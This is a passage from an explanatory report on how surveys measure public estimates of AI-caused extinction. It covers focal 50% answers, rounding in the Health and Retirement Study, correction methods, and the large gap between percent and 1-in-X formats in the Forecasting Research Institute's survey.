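Someone who answers 50% in a survey about extinction may believe that the chances are even, or may have no idea but need to enter a number. The AI polls described so far did not include a question to distinguish the two. Psychologists and economists have studied 50% answers since the 1990s in questions about health, survival and the stock market, and their results suggest that many of these answers do not express a belief about probability.

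### The phrase behind the number

In the 1990s several surveys asked people to estimate the chances of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?*, noticed an unexpected "blip" at 50 in the answers, since few respondents could have had a good reason to think such an event had a 50% chance of happening. In two studies of the cause, they found that the blip appeared when respondents had to produce a number themselves and vanished when the response scale showed explicit options.

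Respondents who believed the chance was even could still have chosen 50 on the scale. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin concluded that some people were using the number to mean "fifty-fifty", an everyday phrase that often means "I have no idea". On this account, a person who knows little about a risk thinks that it could go either way, which brings the phrase to mind, and then writes 50 in the empty box because a number is required. A visible scale interrupts this process by getting people to think in numbers before they settle on a phrase.

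Some people answer 50% because they don't know what the probability is, which researchers call *epistemic uncertainty*. Someone who knows that a coin is fair also answers 50% for heads, but that person does know the probability. Researchers can't distinguish these two people by their numerical answers alone.

However, a scale doesn't give people new knowledge, so someone who had no idea before seeing it may now choose 10 or 30 instead of 50. The disappearance of the blip is good evidence that the excess 50s were not firm beliefs, but the answers that replace them may be no better founded, and they are harder to spot.

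In *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* (2000), Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and others found more 50% answers among children, people with less education and people with lower *numeracy* (skill with numbers). They also found more for events that people felt they could not control. These patterns fit the "no idea" reading, but the evidence is indirect because it doesn't show what any particular person meant.

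### Asking people whether they know

Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, tested this more directly by asking respondents about their answers. In the study, 1,020 people judged their chances of living or dying in the next 10 years and indicated whether each figure was a good estimate or whether they did not know the chances. They were more likely to say they did not know when they had answered 50 than when they had given another number.

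The follow-up also helped explain why less educated and less numerate people answered 50 more often. The statistical analysis traced this to their saying more often that they did not know. People who said so also gave less accurate answers by an indirect measure. A sensible estimate of one's own survival should vary with age and illness, and their answers correlated less strongly with age, diseases and visits to specialists than the answers people called good estimates. Answers with weaker correlations can still be somewhat informative, and a person who says "I don't know" may have a rough idea but be reluctant to call it a good estimate.

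Some people who answer 50 may instead hold a belief near 50%. For example, it is reasonable to think that a fund has an even chance of gaining value over a year. In 2008 the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, therefore added a follow-up for people who gave 50 as the chance that shares in a mutual fund would rise. They could say either that a rise and a fall were about equally likely or that they were unsure about the chances. Analysts then excluded those who were unsure and kept the other 50s as real estimates.

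Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, found a way to test such answers without asking people to explain them. In an American survey from 1999 to 2001, respondents imagined putting $1,000 into a mutual fund and gave the lowest and highest amounts it might be worth a year later. They then gave the percent chance that it would be worth more than each of four amounts, which were based partly on their first two answers. Someone who named $600 and $1,100 would get questions about $500, $900, $1,000 and $1,100. Because this person named $600 as the lowest possible value, they should put the chance of exceeding $500 close to 100%, and an answer of 50% would contradict their earlier answer.

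Gouret focused on the first of the four probabilities and classified an answer as uninformative if it was too far from any estimate that the respondent's lowest and highest values could support. At least 65% of the answers of 50% were uninformative by this test. The figure is a minimum because Gouret left an answer unclassified when weak assumptions were not enough to classify it.

The 65% may still be too high for other questions. For 70% of respondents, the first of the four amounts was no higher than the lowest value they had named. A consistent person would hardly ever answer 50 in that case, so sincere 50s were unlikely. They should be more common on questions where people can reasonably believe in an even chance.

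Gouret also found that 50s made up at most 70% of the uninformative answers. Most of the others were ordinary round numbers. A follow-up given only to people who answered 50, like the one from 2008, would therefore miss at least 30% of the uninformative answers. Bruine de Bruin and Carman avoided this problem by including people who gave other numbers.

In *Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs from Subjective Survival Data*, Hudomiet and Willis (2012) model answers to questions about survival, treating 0 and 100, as well as 50, as signs that a person is very unsure of the probability. If that is also right for extinction, some of the many zeros in these surveys may come from people who are no more certain than those who answer 50.

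### Scales and "don't know" options

Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, returned to the effect of the response format with a nationally representative Dutch sample. They randomly assigned respondents to estimate the probability of health events, such as dying or getting the flu, in one of three formats: an open-ended question, a line from 0% to 100%, or the same line with a magnifier that appeared when respondents clicked on the line. Because assignment was random, differences between the groups' answers can be attributed to the format.

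Both lines reduced the use of 50, as well as 0 and 100, compared with the open-ended question. The effect was strongest among people with low numeracy. Answers in all three formats correlated with people's health behaviour and outcomes. Where the correlations differed, they were slightly stronger for the lines, so the answers that replaced the 50s were at least not pure noise. Respondents liked the plain line best.

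In a survey on extinction, fewer 50s should lower the mean, but the reduction in zeros should raise it. The median changes only if answers move from one side of it to the other, for instance from 50 to 10.

A pollster can also let people say that they don't know. *Don't know responding and estimates of perceived risk* describes an experiment in which 960 participants answered questions about four health issues, with or without a "don't know" option. Those given the option used it for 3.5% to 12.7% of answers, depending on the question. More than a quarter used it at least once, but only 2.7% used it for more than half of the questions. Not knowing therefore depended more on the issue than on the person, so a researcher cannot identify the people with no view on AI from their answers about something else.

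In the same experiment, estimates of personal risk were higher in the group that could answer "don't know". One likely reason is that people who would have chosen "don't know" tend to give low answers when they have to give an estimate. If they had all chosen the middle of the scale instead, and everyone else thought the risks were small, letting them answer "don't know" would have lowered the average. The calculation that treats all of Public First's "don't know" respondents as answering 50% may therefore be wrong, since some of them might have typed 0 or 1.

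### Redistributing the excess

In *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) proposed two procedures for correcting open-ended answers that have already been collected. Both estimate how many people would have answered 50 if they had seen a numerical scale, then redistribute the excess 50s.

An invented example shows the steps. Suppose that 100 people answer an open-ended question and 20 of them say 50.

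1. Estimate how many would have said 50 on a visible scale, for instance from a similar group that used one. Say the figure is 8.
2. Subtract it from the actual number. The excess is 12 answers.
3. Keep 8 answers at 50 and share out the other 12 among the remaining values. One simple rule is to follow the pattern of the 80 people who did not say 50. Each value's count then rises by 12/80, or 15%, so if 20 people said 1, the corrected count is 23.

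The correction applies to the distribution for the whole group and not to each person's answer, because it does not identify which 12 of the 20 people had no idea.

Bruine de Bruin and colleagues checked both procedures against some of their earlier data, then applied them to the judgments of experts on groundwater pollution and on bioremediation, the use of living organisms to clean up pollution. The problem evidently affects experts as well as the public.

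The first step needs a good estimate of how many 50s to expect, and that number may vary by subject. The sharing rule in the third step assumes that people with no idea would otherwise have answered like everyone else. The experiment with the "don't know" option gives some reason to doubt this.

A more basic objection is that people have to form perceptions of risk, and some may not have done so when a researcher asks, according to *Dismissing "Don't Know" Responses to Perceived Risk Survey Items Threatens the Validity* of research on behaviour change. If so, redistribution gives these people a belief they never had. Dropping their answers avoids that, but the result then describes only people with a view, who are likely to be more educated and more numerate than the public as a whole.

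### What dropping the 50s does to the median and mean

If the median is below 50, dropping uninformative 50s can lower it but cannot raise it, because all the dropped answers are above the median. If they make up a share *s* of all answers, the remaining answers make up 1 − *s*, and half of those lie below the new median. The new median is therefore at the (1 − *s*)/2 position in the original ranking. For example, if 20% of all answers are uninformative 50s, the new median is the old 40th percentile.

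The mean can be recalculated without ranking the answers. If the original mean is *M* and a share *s* of all answers are uninformative 50s, those answers contribute 50*s* to *M*, and the mean without them is (*M* − 50*s*)/(1 − *s*).

In the ten invented answers from the start, two are 50s, so *s* is 0.2. Dropping both cuts the median from 7.5% to 3% and the mean from 23.7% to 17.1%. If only one of the two people who answered 50 had no idea, dropping that answer cuts the median to 5% and the mean to 20.8%. Dropping both 50s, the zeros and the 100, as a strict reading of Hudomiet and Willis might suggest, leaves a median of 5% and a mean of 7.4%. This median is higher than after dropping the 50s alone because the zeros were among the lowest answers.

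Published counts from the 2018 American survey on extinction from any cause show that at most 6% of respondents answered 50% for the next 50 years. Excluding them could lower the mean from 8% to about 5%. The median would stay at 1%, because it would move no lower than the 47th percentile of the original answers, which is still in the middle of the large group that answered 1%. For the next 100 years, at most 13% answered 50%. Excluding that many would lower the mean from 16% to about 11% and put the median somewhere between 1% and 5%.

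Rethink Priorities did not publish how many people answered 50% in its 2023 poll on AI, so estimating the effect of those answers requires guessing their number. The table starts from the poll's mean of 26%.

| Uninformative 50s, as a share of all answers | Old percentile that becomes the median | New mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5th | 24.7% |
| 10% | 45th | 23.3% |
| 20% | 40th | 20.0% |
| 30% | 35th | 15.7% |

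Even if a fifth of the population had answered 50 without any idea of the chance, the mean without their answers would still be 20%. The median could change much more in relative terms, because it would move to the original 40th percentile, which might be 10% or 5% depending on how many people gave each low answer.

### From health risks to extinction

None of these experiments was about AI or human extinction. Most concerned illness and death, and Gouret's data concerned money. The results apply to estimates of AI-caused extinction only if people react to a question about extinction much as they do to one about their own health, with "fifty-fifty" coming to mind when they have no answer.

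There are two reasons to expect the habit to be at least as strong for questions about AI-caused extinction. Few people feel that they can control whether AI wipes out humanity, and the study from 2000 found that people gave more answers of 50% for events that felt beyond their control. Many people also seem to have no view. In Public First's poll, 28% said they did not know, more than twice the highest share for any question in the health experiment, although the samples and the questions differed in other ways too.

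But the share of sincere 50s may also be larger. Breast cancer statistics make 50% look like a mistake for most women, but there is no record of past cases that could show 50% is wrong for extinction from AI. In the Public First poll, 7% of respondents chose "1 in 2" and another 7% chose something higher, even though they could have said that they did not know. Some who chose "1 in 2" may have done so carelessly, but it would be hard to argue that all of them lacked an opinion. Deleting every 50 would therefore also remove sincere answers.

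Estimates of extinction are also harder to check. Bruine de Bruin and Carman could compare estimates of survival with respondents' age and illness, but no personal fact can be used to check estimates of extinction in the same way. A survey could more easily test consistency by asking the same people about extinction from AI and extinction from any cause, in random order, and counting how many give the higher figure for AI. It could also ask everyone, whatever number they gave, whether that number was an estimate or a guess, and show a random half of the sample a marked scale instead of an empty box.

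## Rounding in the US Health and Retirement Study

People also round to numbers other than 50. Someone who answers 10% may believe exactly 10%, or anything between about 5% and 15%. The Health and Retirement Study, whose 2008 wave asked people what they meant by 50, can help distinguish these cases because it asks the same people dozens of percent-chance questions. Someone who answers 3, 40 and 85 to three of them clearly does not round everything to 0, 50 or 100.

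The study began in 1992 and interviews Americans aged 50 and over, along with their spouses, every two years. Each round of interviews from 2002 to 2014 included between 22 and 38 percent-chance questions about health, personal finances and the economy. None was about AI or human extinction. The closest was about the chance of an economic depression in the United States within 10 years.

*Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions* (Kleinjans and van Soest, 2010) quotes the survey's instructions, in which 0 means "absolutely no chance" and someone who thinks rain is very unlikely tomorrow "might say that there is a 10 percent chance". This example may encourage people to give round numbers for unlikely events.

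### How often people give round numbers

Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, found strong evidence of rounding in the study and showed that some people round much more coarsely than others. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, then combined the seven waves from 2002 to 2014, which gave them an average of 107 answers per person. Three of the questions show the typical pattern:

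| Answer | Living to 75 | Moving to a nursing home within 5 years | US depression within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 100 | 20.4% | 42.6% | 14.8% |
| 50 | 21.9% | 12.0% | 23.4% |
| 25 or 75 | 8.2% | 3.9% | 8.3% |
| Other multiples of 10 | 39.0% | 26.8% | 39.8% |
| Other multiples of 5 | 5.2% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Any other number | 1.4% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| No answer | 3.8% | 5.9% | 6.9% |

Round answers can still carry information. Between the 2006 and 2008 waves, when the financial crisis struck, the share of respondents who said a depression was certain rose from 6.0% to 13.7%, and the share who answered 50 fell from 23.8% to 19.4%.

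About half of respondents were more precise near the ends of the scale (below 25 or above 75) than in the middle. The share ranged from 40% on questions about the economy to 61% on questions about personal finances. Only about 5% were more precise in the middle. This helps surveys on extinction, where most answers are low. But on questions about the economy, only about 9% of respondents gave precise enough answers near the ends for Giustinelli and colleagues to conclude that those respondents rounded to the nearest 1%.

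People also seem to use very low numbers differently across surveys. In the 2014 wave, 40% of respondents put their chance of moving to a nursing home at 0, and only 2.8% gave a figure from 1 to 4. In the 2018 online survey on human extinction, 34% answered 0 for the next 50 years and 19% answered exactly 1. The subject or the method of asking may explain the difference. *Video in Survey Interviews* reports that more people gave rounded answers in live video interviews than in web surveys. Online polls about AI may therefore contain less rounding than the Health and Retirement Study.

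### How stable the habits are

If people have lasting rounding habits, researchers can use their answers to some questions to interpret their answers to others. To test whether these habits last, Giustinelli and colleagues used the twelve questions that appeared in every wave. They sorted respondents into seven categories, mostly by the most precise answer each person gave. Between one wave and the next, 41% to 44% of people stayed in the same category and another 37% to 39% moved to a neighbouring one.

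Much of the stability that Giustinelli and colleagues call "remarkable" would arise by chance, because two of the categories contain about three quarters of all respondents. If people's categories in 2006 and 2008 had been unrelated, about 30% would have stayed in the same category, and about 70% would have stayed or moved to an adjacent one. The actual figures were 41% and 79%. People seem to have rounding habits, but fairly loose ones. The test may understate the stability of these habits, since a single unusually precise answer can change a person's category.

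### From answers to intervals

Manski and Molinari proposed inferring a person's rounding habit from all of their answers, then replacing each answer with a *rounding interval*, the range of beliefs it could stand for. Giustinelli and colleagues refined this method by inferring separate habits for each question topic, and for the ends and the middle of the scale.

Suppose a respondent answers four questions about money with 5, 30, 60 and 85.

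1. The answers near the ends, 5 and 85, are multiples of 5. The answers in the middle, 30 and 60, are multiples of 10. The method infers that this person rounds to the nearest 5 near the ends and to the nearest 10 in the middle.
2. The answer of 5 becomes 2.5–7.5, and 85 becomes 82.5–87.5. The answer of 30 becomes 25–35, and 60 becomes 55–65.

If the same person answered a fifth question with 2 and gave no other answer that precise, the method would infer the same rounding habit and replace the 2 with the range 0–4.5. If the person also answered a sixth question with 98, the method would infer rounding to the nearest 1 near the ends of the scale and treat 2, 5, 85 and 98 as exact.

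The 2010 version placed someone in a more precise group on the basis of a single precise answer, while the refined version requires at least two. The stricter rule makes some intervals wider than necessary, but these still contain the person's belief, whereas an interval that is too narrow may exclude it. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari validated the method with answers from the 2016 wave in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations* (2022), the journal version of the study.

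The method needs many answers from each person. Between 10% and 20% of respondents seemed to use only 0, 50 and 100 when Giustinelli and colleagues counted just the twelve questions common to all waves, but the share fell to between 4% and 6% when they counted all the questions in a wave. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Ying 2017), a bachelor's thesis that replicated the 2010 study, found a similar effect on the intervals. The share of respondents with an interval 50 points wide for their chance of living to 75 fell from 9% to 1% when the thesis used all their answers instead of only their health answers.

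Rounding habits also vary between populations. Ying compared Americans and Europeans on twelve questions each and found that the most precise answer was a multiple of 10 for about 40% of the Americans and 68% of the Europeans. In the American study, people with more education or higher cognitive scores rounded less, and people over 80 rounded more than those in their fifties. A pollster therefore cannot assume that adults in general round the way older Americans do.

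### Separating rounded 50s from focal ones

The interval method treats a 50 like any other answer, although some people use it to mean that they have no idea. Kleinjans and van Soest built a statistical model in which a person can refuse to answer, give 50 as a *focal answer* (one chosen because it stands out, whatever the person believes), or report a belief rounded to the nearest 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50.

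In the model, the heaps at 0 and 100 help determine how much of the heap at 50 comes from rounding. People who round to the nearest 50 report beliefs below 25 as 0 and beliefs above 75 as 100. If such rounding caused a large heap at 50, there should usually be large heaps at 0 and 100 too. When those are missing, the model treats the extra 50s as focal answers.

Kleinjans and van Soest applied the model to four questions from the waves between 1994 and 2006. The table gives results for the latest wave that included each question.

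| Chance of | Answered 50 | Estimated focal 50s, as a share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Health limiting work within 10 years | 31.8% | 22.1% |
| Working full-time after 62 | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| Receiving an inheritance within 10 years | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Leaving at least $10,000 | 6.7% | 0.05% |

About 70% of the 50s were focal on the health question, compared with less than 1% on the question about leaving $10,000. The difference makes sense because most people know roughly what they own, but few can predict their health. Extinction from AI is probably more like the health question in this respect. But the model assumes beliefs follow a bell-shaped curve cut off at 0 and 100, which may fit beliefs about extinction poorly.

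The later journal version, *Rounding, focal point answers and nonresponse to subjective probability questions* (2014), again found that focal answers of 50 mattered for some questions, but allowing for them and for rounding had little effect on the estimated distribution of beliefs.

In *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, Gouret (2016) used survey questions that allowed a separate check on rounding and found that a substantial share of answers were very coarsely rounded, including most 50s and many multiples of 10. An answer of 10 may therefore sometimes stand for a much wider range than 5–15.

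### Why people say they round

The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, asked people directly. In its July 2024 survey, households spread 100% across several ranges of future inflation. Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, report that 92% of households used only multiples of 5 and 71% used only multiples of 10. The survey then asked those who had given round numbers for their main reason, and 2,174 replied:

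- 41% said that the round numbers were their actual expectations.
- 24% wanted to simplify their answer.
- 14% were uncertain.
- 7% wanted to save time.
- The rest gave other reasons, such as not being familiar with probability or inflation.

The 14% who said they rounded because they were uncertain did not spread their probabilities over a significantly wider range of inflation rates than the others. A round number is therefore weak evidence that a person is unsure. However, German adults have experience of inflation, so uncertainty may be a more common reason for rounding when people estimate the chance of extinction from AI.

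The most common reason also raises a problem for the interval method, which assumes that people have an exact belief and round it when they answer. Someone who expects "about 10%" may have no more exact figure in mind. Giustinelli and colleagues note that the method still works if the belief is a range, as long as the rounding interval contains the whole range. They suggest letting people answer with a range if they prefer.

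### What an answer of 0 can stand for

In the June 2023 poll on AI, an estimated 13% of American adults put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0. The table shows how the two-stage method would interpret those answers if it could identify each person's rounding habit. The third column gives the share of people in the Health and Retirement Study with each habit on questions about the economy, calculated from the published classifications. The last column shows how far the poll's mean of 26% could rise if everyone who answered 0 had that habit and believed the highest probability consistent with it.

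| Habit near the ends of the scale | Belief behind a 0 | Share with this habit | Largest rise in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds to the nearest 1 | Exactly 0% | 10% | None |
| Rounds to the nearest 5 | 0–2.5% | 28% | 0.3 points |
| Rounds to the nearest 10 | 0–5% | 51% | 0.7 points |
| Uses only 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 | 0–12.5% | 2% | 1.6 points |
| Uses only 0, 50 and 100 | 0–25% | 4% | 3.3 points |
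| Uses only 0 and 100 | 0–50% | 2% | 6.5 points |

If the 13% of people who answered 0 all meant 2.5%, the mean would rise by 13% of 2.5, or about 0.3 points. If they had the same mix of rounding habits as the older Americans in the study, the mean could rise by at most about 0.8 points. The true limit may be somewhat higher, because people who round coarsely are more likely to answer 0.

The zeros therefore have little effect on the mean, but they can hide large differences in belief. If two people round to the nearest 5, one who believes 2% and one who believes 0.0001% would both answer 0, although the first probability is 20,000 times the second.

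The top row of the table is too strict for a question about extinction. Giustinelli and colleagues take a 0 from the most precise respondents to mean exactly 0, whereas Kleinjans and van Soest allow it to mean any probability below 0.5%. The difference hardly matters for retirement plans, but the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, which becomes 0 when rounded to the nearest whole percent. Some members of the public who answer 0 could therefore hold the same view as the median superforecaster.

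### How far uncertain answers can move the mean and median

Focal 50s create much more uncertainty about the mean than zeros do. Suppose a tenth of the public answered 50 in the June poll without having any idea of the chance. Those answers would contribute 5 points to the mean of 26%. If each could stand for any belief from 0% to 100%, their correct contribution could be anywhere from 0 to 10 points, and the mean anywhere from 21% to 31%. The median of 15% could not rise, and it would fall at most to the original 40th percentile, if everyone in that tenth believed 0%.

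The ten invented answers from earlier (0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 50 and 100) show how to calculate such limits for a whole survey. Suppose the two people who answered 1 round to the nearest 1, and the others round to the nearest 5 near the ends of the scale and to the nearest 10 in the middle. The lowest possible mean is the average of the ten intervals' lower ends, and the highest is the average of their upper ends. The lowest and highest possible medians are the medians of those same lower and upper ends.

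| | Reported | All answers rounded | Both 50s could mean anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23.7% | 21.6–26.1% | 12.6–35.1% |
| Median | 7.5% | 5–10% | 0.5–10% |

These are extreme cases, in which everyone's rounding error goes in the same direction. In a large survey, most errors probably cancel, as when beliefs of 8% and 12% are both rounded to 10%, so the true mean should be well inside the limits. Errors at 0 are an exception. Nobody can believe in a chance below 0%, so rounding to 0 can only lower the mean.

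### What whole-number answers can resolve

Most AI polls ask each person for only one percentage, which usually reveals little about that person's rounding habit. An answer of 7 suggests some precision, but 0 or 50 fits every habit in the table. The 2018 survey on extinction asked three such questions, which is still a small number for identifying a rounding habit. Pollsters could learn more by adding several percent-chance questions about ordinary events, especially unlikely ones.

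Even without this information, whole-number answers can usually distinguish a belief near 1% from one near 15%. Someone who answers 15 is probably rounding to the nearest 5 or more finely, which puts their belief between 12.5% and 17.5%. Even if 15 could mean anything from 10% to 20%, that range would not overlap with the range for an answer of 1, whether 1 meant 0.5–1.5% or any smaller chance.

Whole-number answers cannot distinguish a belief of 0.1% from one of 0.001%. A person who rounds to the nearest 1% would answer 0 in both cases, and someone who doesn't want to call extinction impossible might answer 1 in both. More questions in the same format could show how a person rounds, but not where below 0.5% their belief lies.

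## The survey whose median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million

To distinguish a belief of 0.1% from one of 0.001%, a survey needs a format that makes very small answers easy to give. The Forecasting Research Institute tried one in a public survey run alongside its 2022 tournament on existential risks. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tournament's superforecasters and experts argued with each other for four months. The public respondents only filled in a survey with some of the same questions. They were 912 college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States according to Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute.

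The institute recruited them on Prolific, the website that Rethink Priorities used for its 2023 poll. When they answered in percent, they gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. Their median for AI was between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this had raised the question of whether the institute could have just asked random people on the internet.

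The institute then asked the same people a different question. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents estimated each risk by filling in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percent | Median in the 1-in-X format | Ratio |
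|---|---|---|---|
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million (0.0000033%) | 600,000 |
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million (0.0000067%) | 750,000 |

The 1 in 30 million figure is for extinction caused by AI, though one widely read reanalysis of the tournament mistakenly gives it as the figure for extinction from any cause.

Karger pointed out that the gap would matter a great deal in a cost-benefit analysis. With a world population of 8 billion, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270.

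The follow-up also casts doubt on the seemingly reliable median estimate of 5% for extinction from any cause over roughly a century. The 2018 survey on Mechanical Turk and the American survey by Coleman and colleagues both found that median, and the institute's graduates gave 5% as well. The Mechanical Turk respondents and the graduates typed their answers as percentages, so their agreement may reflect how people use percentages more than how likely they think extinction is.

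The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes hardly changed, going from 40% in the first survey to 50% in the follow-up. Respondents may have had a fairly stable sense of how AI compares with other dangers but almost no sense of the absolute level of risk, though two pairs of medians are weak evidence for this.

The 2% for AI is far below the 15% that Rethink Priorities found a year later, although both surveys asked for percentages and set the same deadline. The institute's respondents were all graduates, and they answered before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They also estimated several risks, which may have discouraged them from attributing a large share of the danger to any one risk.

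### Why the answers fell

Karger suspects that people who give a low percentage often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. On this view, many respondents believe only that extinction is very unlikely, and the number they give depends on how the question is asked. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a New York Times podcast that she was an optimist about AI and then put the chance of it causing human extinction at about 15%.

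A vague belief explains how the answers could move so far, but not what moved them. The follow-up added the examples and also replaced the percentage with a 1-in-X blank. The published medians come from people who got both changes, so they don't show the effect of either one alone.

The blank could have lowered the answers even without the examples. People mostly see percentages used for events that might well happen, such as a party winning an election, and odds used for rare ones, such as winning a lottery. For this reason, one reader of the institute's report expected most of the effect to remain with minimal examples. The same reader observed that 0.1% feels like a low estimate while 1 in 1,000 feels like a high one, although they are equal. Someone who wants to say that extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might therefore answer 0.1% when asked for a percentage, but give a chance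 far smaller than 1 in 1,000 when asked for odds.

But respondents to the first survey could enter decimals. According to the reanalysis, their median for extinction from AI was 0.001% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. A median of 0.001% cannot come from whole numbers, so at least some people near the middle typed decimals. This weakens the idea that respondents gave 2% for 2100 because they couldn't enter less in a percentage box, but doesn't refute it, since nearly half of them could have typed 0 for 2030 and only a handful a tiny decimal.

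The examples could have affected the estimates through *anchoring*, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number that people have just seen. Both follow-up medians are within a factor of three of the chance that a newborn becomes president. In a further test, the institute removed the lowest of the example probabilities, and several respondents then chose the lowest number still on the list, which is more direct evidence of anchoring. Karger was unsure how to interpret this. These respondents may be badly calibrated, or they may be using the lowest number on the list, whatever it is, to say that the risk is very low.

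If respondents are choosing their answers by position on the list, 1 in 30 million is no more their real estimate than 2% was. A list with rarer events at the bottom could have produced a median of 1 in a billion.

With the 1-in-X format, unlike with percentages, a frightened respondent could also mistake a larger X for a larger chance, enter a huge number, and be counted among the least worried. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* suggests stating a figure in several formats to avoid such misunderstandings. An online survey could easily do this by displaying "1 in 50" when someone types 2%, or "0.0000033%" when someone types 1 in 30 million, and asking whether that is what they meant.

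### Separating the format from the examples

Another reader thought the many rare examples were a more likely cause than the switch to odds, and proposed two versions of the survey to follow. One would ask for percentages but show the rare events, including lightning (0.0003%) and the presidency (0.00001%). The other would ask for 1-in-X odds but show only fairly common events, such as rolling a five with a die (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100).

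Suppose the version with percentages and examples of rare events had a median of 0.001%. The drop from 2% to 0.001%, or 3.3 orders of magnitude, would be the effect of the examples when people answer in percent. The further drop to 1 in 30 million, or 2.5 orders of magnitude, would be the effect of the format once people have seen the examples. The other version is still necessary, because the format may have a larger or smaller effect on people who have not seen the examples.

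The institute would need to assign people to the versions at random. A group that answers the original percent question twice would also help, because the follow-up respondents had already thought about extinction once, and reconsidering may have caused some of the change. The institute's test with the lowest examples removed is close to the reader's second version, but Karger gave no median for it.

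Stan Pinsent, commenting on the institute's research plans, suggested asking people to choose a range spanning one order of magnitude and then narrow it down. This avoids relying on what respondents know about lightning. But they would still be choosing from a list, and Greenberg's medians show how unstable such answers can be. Pinsent also proposed showing people what their answers imply together. Someone who gives 2% for AI and 5% for all causes could be told that this makes AI 40% of the total risk, and could then change either number.

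### Practising on risks with known answers

Researchers can test which format gives better estimates by asking about risks with good records, since nobody can check an estimate of extinction by 2100. Karger tried this during the interview by asking Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people and changed the guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the answer is around 1 in 50,000.

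Here the example raised the estimate by giving Rodriguez something to reason from. Lightning and stings are both rare causes of death, and most people have some idea which is more common. The chance of becoming president can show a respondent how small 1 in 10 million is, but it doesn't help them judge whether AI is more or less likely than that to kill everyone. This makes it hard to tell whether the examples in the follow-up improved people's answers or merely replaced one arbitrary number with another. Karger guessed that examples from across the whole range of probabilities would help, because most people rarely have to think about chances of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

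Morris (2023) and the institute had set out plans for this work a year earlier in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, which discusses the next version of the tournament (the XPT). They note that people tend to treat a tiny chance as 0 until someone asks them to think about it, and then exaggerate it. If so, a survey question about extinction changes the belief it is meant to measure. The institute proposed to test whether skilled forecasters give consistent answers about very small chances and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the right answer is known. It also considered asking only whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning.

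Some advocates of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat a forecast of 0.000001% for a catastrophe as if it were 0.001%. Pinsent replied that the mistakes are probably mostly overestimates. People seldom think about chances as small as 0.000001%, so 0.001% seems to them low enough for the most unlikely events, and they say it when they mean something much smaller. The follow-up fits this explanation if the 1-in-X answers are closer to what people believe, but that is disputed.

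By September 2024 a larger experiment, led by the institute's collaborator Pavel Atanasov, had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. Karger said some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others, but did not yet know whether the result would hold up.

The original respondents also provide some indirect evidence. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked forecasts on 38 short-term questions whose answers were known by then, and the educated public did substantially worse than both the experts and the superforecasters. Within the public sample, people with more accurate short-term forecasts tended to give lower estimates of existential risk. Weak forecasters would produce this pattern if they inflate small chances when they answer in percent. But people who rush through a survey typing 50 would also do badly on short-term questions and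 give high estimates of extinction risk, so the pattern may have little to do with small probabilities.

### How the mean can hold up when the median collapses

The median could have fallen 600,000-fold even if almost half of the respondents gave exactly the same answer twice. Suppose that 55% of them answered 2% or less in the first survey. If all of them then answered 1 in 30 million and nobody else changed their answer, the median would fall from 2% to 1 in 30 million, but the mean would fall by at most 1.1 percentage points (55% of 2%). The median would fall just as far if every respondent switched to 1 in 30 million, but then the mean would also fall to 1 in 30 million.

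It takes only a few high answers to hold the mean up. If 5% of people answer 1 in 2 in either format, they contribute 2.5 points on their own, so the mean stays at 2.5% or more whatever everyone else says. Here is an invented survey of 100 people in which most of the others lower their answers considerably:

| People | Answer in percent | Answer in the 1-in-X format |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 1 in 1 billion |
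| 25 | 1% | 1 in 30 million |
| 10 | 2% | 1 in 30 million |
| 20 | 5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 12 | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 8 | 20% | 1 in 10 |
| 5 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| **Median** | **2%** | **1 in 30 million** |
| **Mean** | **6.8%** | **3.4%** |

The median falls by a factor of 600,000 and the mean by a factor of two.

Real surveys show the same tendency, though none is a clean comparison. Greenberg's medians differed by a factor of 100,000, while the means differed by less than a factor of two. Public First's list of odds produced a median one-fifteenth of Rethink Priorities' median, but a mean about half of Rethink Priorities' mean.

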